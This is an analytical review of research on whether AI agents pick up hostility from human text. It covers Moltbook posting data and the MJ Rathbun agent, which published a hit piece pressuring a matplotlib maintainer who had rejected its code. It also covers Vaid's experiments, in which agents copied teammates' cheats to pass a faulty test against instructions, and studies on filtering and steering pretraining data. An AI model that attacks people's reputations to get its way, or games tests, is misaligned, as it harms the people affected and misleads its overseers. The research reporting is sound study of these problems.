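A hostile post on an AI-only platform may exist because a person asked for it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. An unsecured database also let people post as any agent.

Li tried to separate the agents that ran by themselves from the ones that people were prompting. An agent that posts only when OpenClaw wakes it should do so at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any time. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation for each agent:

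coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent with gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation of about 0.2. An agent with gaps of 10 minutes, 20 minutes and 11.5 hours has the same average gap, but its coefficient is about 1.3. Li interpreted values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% appeared autonomous and 54.8% appeared human-influenced, with the rest in between.

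Posting times are indirect evidence of human involvement. A spammer's script can post at regular intervals, and an agent that decides each time it runs whether it has anything to add will post irregularly without human prompting. Li's main check relied on a 44-hour shutdown after the security breach. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents active in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. Li says this is because regular posters had to wait for their owners to notice the outage and reconnect them. But Li also reports a surge of regular posters in the first few days after the restart, and says this is because they needed no manual reconnection. These explanations contradict each other, so the estimate of 54.8% deserves some caution.

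The calls for an end to humanity, which attracted much attention, were rare. They fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. Li takes the fall as evidence that people had been prompting these posts, but the topic could also have gone out of fashion. The first agent to post such content had timing in the ambiguous range.

Spam also distorted the data. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's main sample, almost all on a single day. 10a Labs found spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute.

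Moltbook's own instructions had large effects too. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to compare activity before and after six changes. When Moltbook redesigned its checklist to tell agents not to post just because some time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. Advice outside the checklist, such as a suggestion to upvote good posts, had little effect. Some habits, including a sycophantic tone, persisted through all six changes. The researchers attribute these to the underlying models, which would make flattery the social habit that most clearly came from them.

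On Chirper, it is less clear how much the owners' instructions mattered. Coppolillo and colleagues had a language model read the descriptions of agents that wrote toxic comments without having replied to a toxic post. They conclude that most of these agents had no instruction to be toxic, but they give the share as 0.68%, probably a typo for 68%. Of the requests for toxic content in the descriptions, 61% were for sexual material and 23% were for hate, so "toxic" on Chirper often meant something other than hostility.

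The Chirper texts came from ten models, with 48% from Nous-Capybara and 35% from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The ten models differ in both pretraining and post-training, but the audit reports its main results for all of them together.

Field data are therefore weak evidence about the effect of training text. A high rate of hostility could come from owners, spammers or instructions, and a low rate could come from post-training that hides what a model learned from its corpus. The data do count against the strongest prediction, that agents trained on human forums will start quarrelling wherever they have an audience. To learn more, someone would have to give the same SOUL.md to agents whose models differ only in their pretraining corpus, and record what they post before reading anyone else's posts.

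### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

One hostile act by an agent is unusually well documented because its target wrote about it at length and the agent's owner later published its instructions. The target, Scott Shambaugh, is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to the library. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code and because he had prepared that task as practice for beginners.

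The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the 1,100-word post as intended to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes him as saying that the post framed the dispute in the language of oppression.

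This case comes closer than any other from these platforms to what the role-model claim predicts. The agent publicly attacked the character of someone who had turned it down, as people often do online. The attack was also convincing. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. One reader of his blog gave the role-model explanation, writing that such an agent just responds the way it sees others respond on the internet.

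The agent's SOUL.md suggests another explanation. It began by calling the agent a "scientific programming God", then instructed it to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to let humans or AI bully it. A model with those lines in its context might well treat a rejection as bullying. But the file also told the agent to prefer charm to cruelty and not to be an asshole, and it contained no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks that people normally need to get past a model's safety training.

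The owner, who remains anonymous, may not have written all of these lines. The owner doesn't know when "Don't stand down" was added or changed, and the agent could edit the file. The standard version that comes with OpenClaw encourages agents to have opinions and invites them to update the file as they learn who they are. The owner says the agent spent some time on Moltbook early on, so it may have picked up ideas there. Long unsupervised sessions can also move a model away from its usual Assistant character.

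The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says that most messages to the agent were very short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His evidence for autonomy includes 59 hours of continuous activity, during which the agent submitted the code, published the attack and later apologised. But the owner's account and the published file cannot be verified.

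If the owner is telling the truth, an agent can publicly attack someone without being told to. But the case doesn't show where the behaviour came from. The owner switched between models from several companies, so it isn't clear which model wrote the post, let alone which training texts led it to write that way.

### Scripted and emergent polarisation

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by simulating a social network, because they then choose the models and write the prompts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites work by He and colleagues (2024) in which groups of language-model agents showed human-like conformity and polarisation.

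The meaning of such a result depends on the personas the researchers assign. If they tell 50 agents that they are cyclists who despise drivers, and another 50 that they are drivers who despise cyclists, agents that trade insults are only following their descriptions. Polarisation emerges only if the camps become more hostile than their personas specify. A good test would start with agents that have mild views on cycle lanes and no opinion of each other, then compare a group that can read one another's posts with a group that can't.

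Emergent polarisation could also come from the network's feed rather than from human examples in the training data. If the feed shows agents only posts they already agree with, the camps may drift apart because neither reads any objections. Researchers would need to vary the feed as well before attributing the polarisation to the training data.

Li and colleagues found no drift into echo chambers on Moltbook. The average content of the posts stabilised quickly, while individual posts remained varied and did not cluster more tightly. Agents also hardly changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. These measures track the meaning and wording of posts, so they could miss two camps that had come to dislike each other, although agents that barely respond to one another are unlikely to form camps.

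### Learning from another agent's example

Agents' hostility on social platforms could come from their training data or from each other's posts, because a hostile line in the context can make the next one more likely. An insult on Moltbook might therefore imitate one that another agent posted an hour earlier. Separating the two sources would require an experiment. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on a different kind of bad behaviour, reward hacking, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

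Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in every case.

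Agents copied the cheating partly because they treated its acceptance as permission. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But permission doesn't explain all the cheating, because 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat in the record. The teammate's code also showed them how to pass a test that honest work always failed.

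After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. Most of the effect therefore did not last beyond the conversation.

Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted, and Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning in the team chat, and only 2 after a second warning.

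These agents were cheating at programming, which involves no hostility. Cheating also solved a problem for them, and insults may spread less easily because they usually solve nothing. A closer test would give a team of agents moderating a forum a shared log showing one of them deleting only drivers' posts and a supervisor accepting it. If the others began to do the same, the forum would become unfair to drivers even though no moderator had learned to dislike them.

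Training data could still play a part. Vaid expected agents to follow their group partly because models learn conformity from human text and because developers train them to produce work that people approve of. On this account, agents learn to conform from people, but the behavior they adopt depends on the group they join.

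## Can changing the training data make agents less hostile?

If agents pick up hostility from human text, people could help by writing more kindly, or developers could help by changing what goes into the corpus. The effect of either change would depend on how much hostile text there is and who writes it.

### How much of the web is hostile?

Openly hateful pages are rarer than comment sections might suggest. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had GPT-4o classify three million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered corpora derived from it. For each of five kinds of harm, the model judged whether a page promoted the harm or covered it neutrally, as a news report or a history would. These are the figures for hate and violence:

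| Corpus | Pages that promote it | Pages that cover it neutrally |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Neutral pages about hatred and violence outnumber hateful ones by about six to one in Common Crawl and twelve to one in FineWeb. Some political abuse, such as a Reddit thread with an obscene question about conservatives, falls under a separate category, "ideological harm", which also covers misinformation. Adding every harmful page in that category would still leave the total below 1%.

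These figures are rough. On 491 pages that experts had labelled, GPT-4o found only 61% of those that promoted hate or violence, and 27% of the pages it put in that category didn't belong there. Mendu and colleagues attribute the errors to pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them.

Older audits classed about 4% of training documents as toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) cites one that found 4.3% in GPT-2's training data, and *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye et al., 2023) reports 4.14% in a different corpus. The GPT-2 audit used Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and both audits set the cut-off at 0.5. In the second corpus, the rate was highest in a collection of unpublished books, at 18%, and below 1% in Wikipedia. Perspective reacts to swearing and obscenity as well as to insults,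 so a crime novel may well score higher than a polite argument for expelling a minority.

### Who writes it?

A few communities start most of the organised hostility on Reddit. Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, found 1,809 raids over 40 months. In a raid, someone posts a hostile link to a discussion in another community, and fellow members follow it to join in. Fewer than 1% of communities started 74% of the raids, often against communities with similar interests but different views. Very active members tended to post the links, while much less active members did most of the attacking.

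*Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2023), led by a different Kumar, counted individual comments instead. It identified 929,000 accounts that had posted at least one severely toxic comment in 18 months. These made up 3.1% of accounts, and their toxic comments made up 0.8% of all comments. But the same accounts also wrote 33% of everything on the site, nearly all of it harmless, so a developer who removed all their comments from a corpus would lose mostly harmless text.

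The size of this minority depends on how toxicity is defined. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. When they lowered the cut-off for severe toxicity from 0.9 to 0.5, the share of accounts with at least one such comment rose from 3.1% to 33.1%. So although few people write the worst abuse, perhaps a third of users are occasionally nasty.

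*Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) found that the most active users were the most toxic on Reddit, while the least active users were the most toxic on Wikipedia.

### Would it help if people behaved better?

According to Shortform's *Mo Gawdat's Approach to AI*, Gawdat thinks AI needs examples of people caring for one another, so he advises people to change how they behave online now, before developers train future models on what they post.

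Most people who take this advice already post little abuse. By the strict definition, 97% of Reddit accounts posted none. If half of all users took the advice, including half of abusive users, and it worked perfectly, severely toxic comments would fall from 0.8% of new comments to 0.4%. The old ones would stay in the archives. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people who post threats are less likely than others to read a book about kindness. Civil users could try to dilute the abuse instead, but they would have to double the number of comments on the site to halve its share. A developer could achieve the same reduction with a mediocre filter, without users' cooperation.

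The advice makes more sense for ordinary rudeness, because many more people contribute to it. People's habits do change. Blumer and Kleinberg found that users of both sites tended to become less toxic over time before 2013 and more toxic afterwards. The advice also makes sense for how people act once a quarrel has started. More than half of Reddit's accounts commented in a thread that contained a toxic comment. A model learns from such threads what usually follows an insult, so a calm reply there could do more good than a kind remark elsewhere.

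### Filtering hostile text out

Filtering gives a model less practice at predicting hostile text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the benefits and drawbacks. Their models are small and old, with 1.5 billion parameters, but the team trained each one from scratch on versions of C4 that differed only in the filter. They tested how readily each model produced toxic text and how well it recognised such text after being fine-tuned to do so.

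| What the filter removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in toxic output | Change in recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Nothing | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Perspective scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and reduced the model's ability to recognise toxicity by only about 5% on average. The loss was larger on hard cases, with the score on one deliberately difficult set of hate speech falling from 84.2 to 75.6. The strictest filter also discarded 39% of the corpus, and scores on unrelated question-answering tests fell by 2.7%, perhaps simply because the model had less text to learn from.

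Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from another corpus, the Pile. Removing the books reduced toxic output by 6.2%, while removing the "social" text barely changed it. The second result is only weak evidence against the idea that models learn hostility from online quarrels, because the social text was only about 1% of the corpus and included film subtitles, office emails and European Parliament proceedings.

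Developers use quality filters to make models better informed by keeping text that resembles Wikipedia and books. Surprisingly, these filters raised toxic output by 7 to 11%.

### Adding 4chan to make a politer model

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output in models before anyone had tried to make them polite, but companies rarely release models in that state. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore tested models after such an attempt, and found that a model trained on some hateful text can end up politer than one trained on very little of it.

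The researchers took hateful text from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and treated it as almost entirely toxic. They trained copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, adding 4chan posts in proportions from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each mixture twice.

They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. Their main method was steering. They found the 30 components of each model whose activity best distinguished toxic from harmless text, then pushed that activity in the harmless direction while the model wrote. One test used prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people. Perspective scored the models' continuations, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

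| Attempt to reduce toxicity | Trained on C4 only | Trained with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without intervention, the 4chan model was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, but it was less toxic with every intervention. Steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%. Above 10%, their toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

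#### Why hateful text might help

Li and colleagues suggest that a model with more experience of toxicity represents it more clearly. A model has far more concepts to represent than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

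Here v is the direction for a concept, with length 1. Entanglement is 0 when v is at right angles to all the other directions, and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them.

If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the direction for medicine, pushing the model away from toxicity will also spoil its writing about medicine, so the developer can't push very hard. The developer can push hard with little damage when the two directions are nearly at right angles.

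The researchers first tested this on a toy model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. When a rare pattern became more common in the training data, its entanglement fell. They then trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the internal activity of the OLMo models. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model with 25% 4chan data. Accuracy improved much more for a few of the model's components, and steering relies on the components where accuracy is highest.

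This explanation is probably incomplete. The models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the 4chan share rose to 25%, but steering worked best at 10%. If all that mattered were how clearly the models represent toxicity, steering should have kept improving too. Perhaps the extra posts also strengthened the tendency toward toxic output that steering has to overcome.

#### How far the result goes

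Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. It cut the average probability given to the correct next token by nearly half in the 4chan model and by about a quarter in the C4 model (geometric averages, calculated from the reported losses). A fair comparison therefore has to use versions with similar damage. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still does much better, because it was less toxic after weak steering than the C4 model was after strong steering. On a second set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts, two versions with nearly equal damage scored 14.3 with 4chan data and 13.3 without, so the 4chan model has no advantage there at that level of damage.

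The preference-training result is more relevant to real assistants, since developers routinely use that method. With preference training, adding 4chan data lowered toxicity on both sets of prompts, from 29.7 to 13.0 on the second set, and did almost no extra damage. The benefit was small with supervised fine-tuning.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the hatred itself helped, because the 4chan models learned from more text in total and from a conversational kind of text that C4 may lack. A control model trained with the same amount of harmless forum chat would test this. The 10% figure doesn't transfer to other models either. Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own best proportion by experiment, and call 25% exaggerated. A larger model has more room for separate concepts, so the few hateful pages in an ordinary corpus might already be enough.

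The 4chan version is also riskier to release for download, because anyone can then run it without the steering, and when they do, it is the nastier of the two.

### Labelling and rewriting

Another approach keeps hostile text in the corpus but labels it. A program rates each piece of text, and the developer inserts the rating beside it. When the trained model is used, the developer starts every text with the good rating. This context makes hostile authors less probable, so they count for less in the weighted average over personas.

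Korbak and colleagues (2023) tried this early on, with models of around 100 million parameters. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that those models produced less toxic text than models that were only fine-tuned to avoid it. Prabhumoye and colleagues wrote the rating as a plain English sentence before each post, stating whether the post was toxic. When Li and colleagues tried that method for comparison, the ToxiGen score fell from 41.4 to 19.0, but the score on the other prompts fell only from 31 to 30.

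Labels are only as accurate as the program that assigns them. Suppose that 16% of the lines in a corpus are hostile, as in the earlier example, and that the program catches 61% of them, as GPT-4o did with hateful and violent pages. About 6 hostile lines in every 100 would then be labeled good. A model given the good label would still write a hostile line about 7% of the time. Deleting the flagged lines would give the same 7%, but the model trained with labels would also have learned how people write when they are openly hostile.

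Maini and colleagues combined labels with rewriting. They scored the harmfulness of web text from 0 to 5. A language model then rewrote passages with moderate scores as lessons, podcasts and other formats that explain the harm. It turned the most harmful passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then rewrote those conversations as essays on the ethics involved.

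The researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material and gave them similar conversational and safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the effects of safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
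|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral essays | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags on harmful text | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the models less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. The safest text may also have covered fewer subjects, which could hurt a model in other ways. The result is compatible with that of Longpre and colleagues, who measured toxic writing before post-training, while Maini and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests after it.

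When the researchers added the tags only during later fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded instead of 8%. But before the maths problems, every model had refused nearly all harmful requests, so a test at that point would have shown no benefit from changing the pretraining data.

Compliance with harmful requests is still a different matter from hostility. A model could refuse to help with fraud and yet sneer at cyclists.

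Rewriting can also remove historical facts, a loss that these percentages don't measure. One of the original pages describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, showing the bodies of three Black victims, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the published opening of the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old picture, and the parent explains that some people did "very hurtful things to others". It omits the place, the date and the fact that such postcards were souvenirs. A model trained on such rewriting might learn to condemn lynching while learning less about what happened.

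### Adding examples of disagreement handled well

Adding both refusals and moral essays lowered Maini and colleagues' figure by almost 14 points. Tice and colleagues likewise improved their results more by adding stories about good AIs than by filtering out stories about bad ones. A developer might therefore upsample text in which people disagree without contempt or someone calms a quarrel.

Such examples should help most when they show what happens after an insult. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 insults, and people answer 500 of them with another insult. A model trained on it will learn to predict retaliation half the time. If the developer adds 1,000 more insults, each with a calm reply, the proportion falls to a quarter. Adding a million politely written recipes instead would leave it at half, because recipes don't show how people answer insults. The developer may therefore have to add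 more hostile text, along with calm replies, to teach a model to respond well to hostility.

Deciding which disagreements went well is difficult. In the Reddit raids that Kumar and colleagues studied, members of the target community tended to take part less afterwards, while the attackers became more active there. This happened less when the defenders replied to their attackers directly and used more angry words. This is only a correlation, and the communities that fought back may have been more resilient to begin with. But a developer who selected only polite threads would exclude these angry replies, and could end up with a model that responds too politely to bullies.

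None of the experiments above tested the effect of adding human arguments that ended well. Examples of refusals come closest, but in a refusal one party asks for something harmful and the other declines, whereas the cyclists and the drivers both want something reasonable.

### What a filter takes with it

Critics of filtering point out that it can silence the people it is meant to protect. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites two 2021 studies which found that removing toxic text marginalises minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. Arnett and colleagues add in *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) that a slur can appear in a discussion of the slur without being offensive. Similarly, people who describe abuse often have to quote it. If a filter deletes a woman's account of the abuse she received but keeps a politely worded defence of her abusers,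 it makes the corpus more hostile to her.

An obvious response is to build a better classifier, and Mendu and colleagues designed theirs to separate pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it. They trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's labels because checking trillions of tokens with a large model would be very expensive. On hate and violence, the smaller model caught only 44% of the pages GPT-4o had flagged, and 41% of its own flags were wrong. It caught 88% of the flagged sexual material, so the difficulty lies in separating promotion of hate and violence from discussion of them, which is the distinction that matters for making agents less hostile.

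Even a fairly accurate filter would remove a lot of useful text, because neutral pages about hate and violence are much more common than hateful ones. In FineWeb, a filter that wrongly removed one in ten of these neutral pages would delete 0.35% of the corpus, which is more than all the hateful pages combined.

Mediators, moderators and historians have another reason to object: they need models that understand conflict. A mediator's assistant has to notice when a remark that sounds mild to outsiders insults the person across the table. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering weakens recognition of toxicity, and Li and colleagues found that adding 4chan data strengthens it. A company could train a separate detection model on unfiltered text or, as Longpre and colleagues recommend, on text with the *least* toxic documents removed. That would suit a tool that only flags posts, but it would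 be less help to an agent that has to work out for itself how to answer a veiled threat.

#### Who decides what counts as hostile?

Someone has to define what the filter removes, and reasonable people disagree about that. Ceron and colleagues had two people judge whether documents supported or opposed various policies. Their agreement was 0.89 for environmental protection but 0.48 for restrictive financial policy, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Contempt is probably no easier to judge than support for a financial policy. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective, the tool used for many of the results above, reflects the values of the people who labelled its examples.

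Filtering out partisan text can also unintentionally tilt a corpus to one side. On a set of news articles, Ceron and colleagues' classifier recognised 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. They built it to measure corpora, but if a developer used it to remove partisan news from a corpus with 100 articles of each kind, 25 right-leaning articles and 41 left-leaning ones would remain at those rates.

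Filters for toxicity could have a similar effect. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that a significant fraction of Twitter users post at least some toxic content, so removing it may change which opinions remain visible. If one side of a dispute swears more, a filter against swearing will remove more of that side's arguments from the corpus, whatever their merits.

Defenders of curation can answer that leaving a corpus alone isn't neutral either. Developers already filter for quality, which raised toxic output in Longpre and colleagues' experiment, and they rarely explain their choices. Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a public report on how much harmful material it contains. It would make sense for the report to also list what the developer removed, and under which definition. Outsiders could then object to specific decisions, though this wouldn't settle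 who ought to make them. Labelling is easier to defend than deletion, because the text stays in the corpus and a later developer can change the labels.

### From toxic text to hostile agents

Li and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct test of the role-model claim, because it varied the amount of human hostility in pretraining and then applied the same later training to every model. But it measured only what the models wrote. Longpre and colleagues and Maini and colleagues also measured text, and none of the three teams gave its models a tool or an account to use, so lower toxicity scores don't establish that an agent would treat people better.

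A direct test would train three models large enough to work as agents: one on an ordinary corpus, one on the same corpus plus 4chan posts, and one on the same corpus plus an equal amount of good-natured forum chat. After identical post-training, each would moderate the same heated threads, and the experimenter would check for favouritism by swapping the camps, as with the cycle-lane thread. Some threads should involve groups that the 4chan board habitually attacks, since a model could learn contempt for those groups and still treat cyclists fairly.

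If the simplest version of the role-model claim is right, the 4chan agent will be the least fair. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it could instead be the fairest if post-training targets hostility. If the agents differed only in the most vicious threads, that would fit the idea that post-training determines how agents behave in ordinary situations, while the corpus determines how they behave in others.
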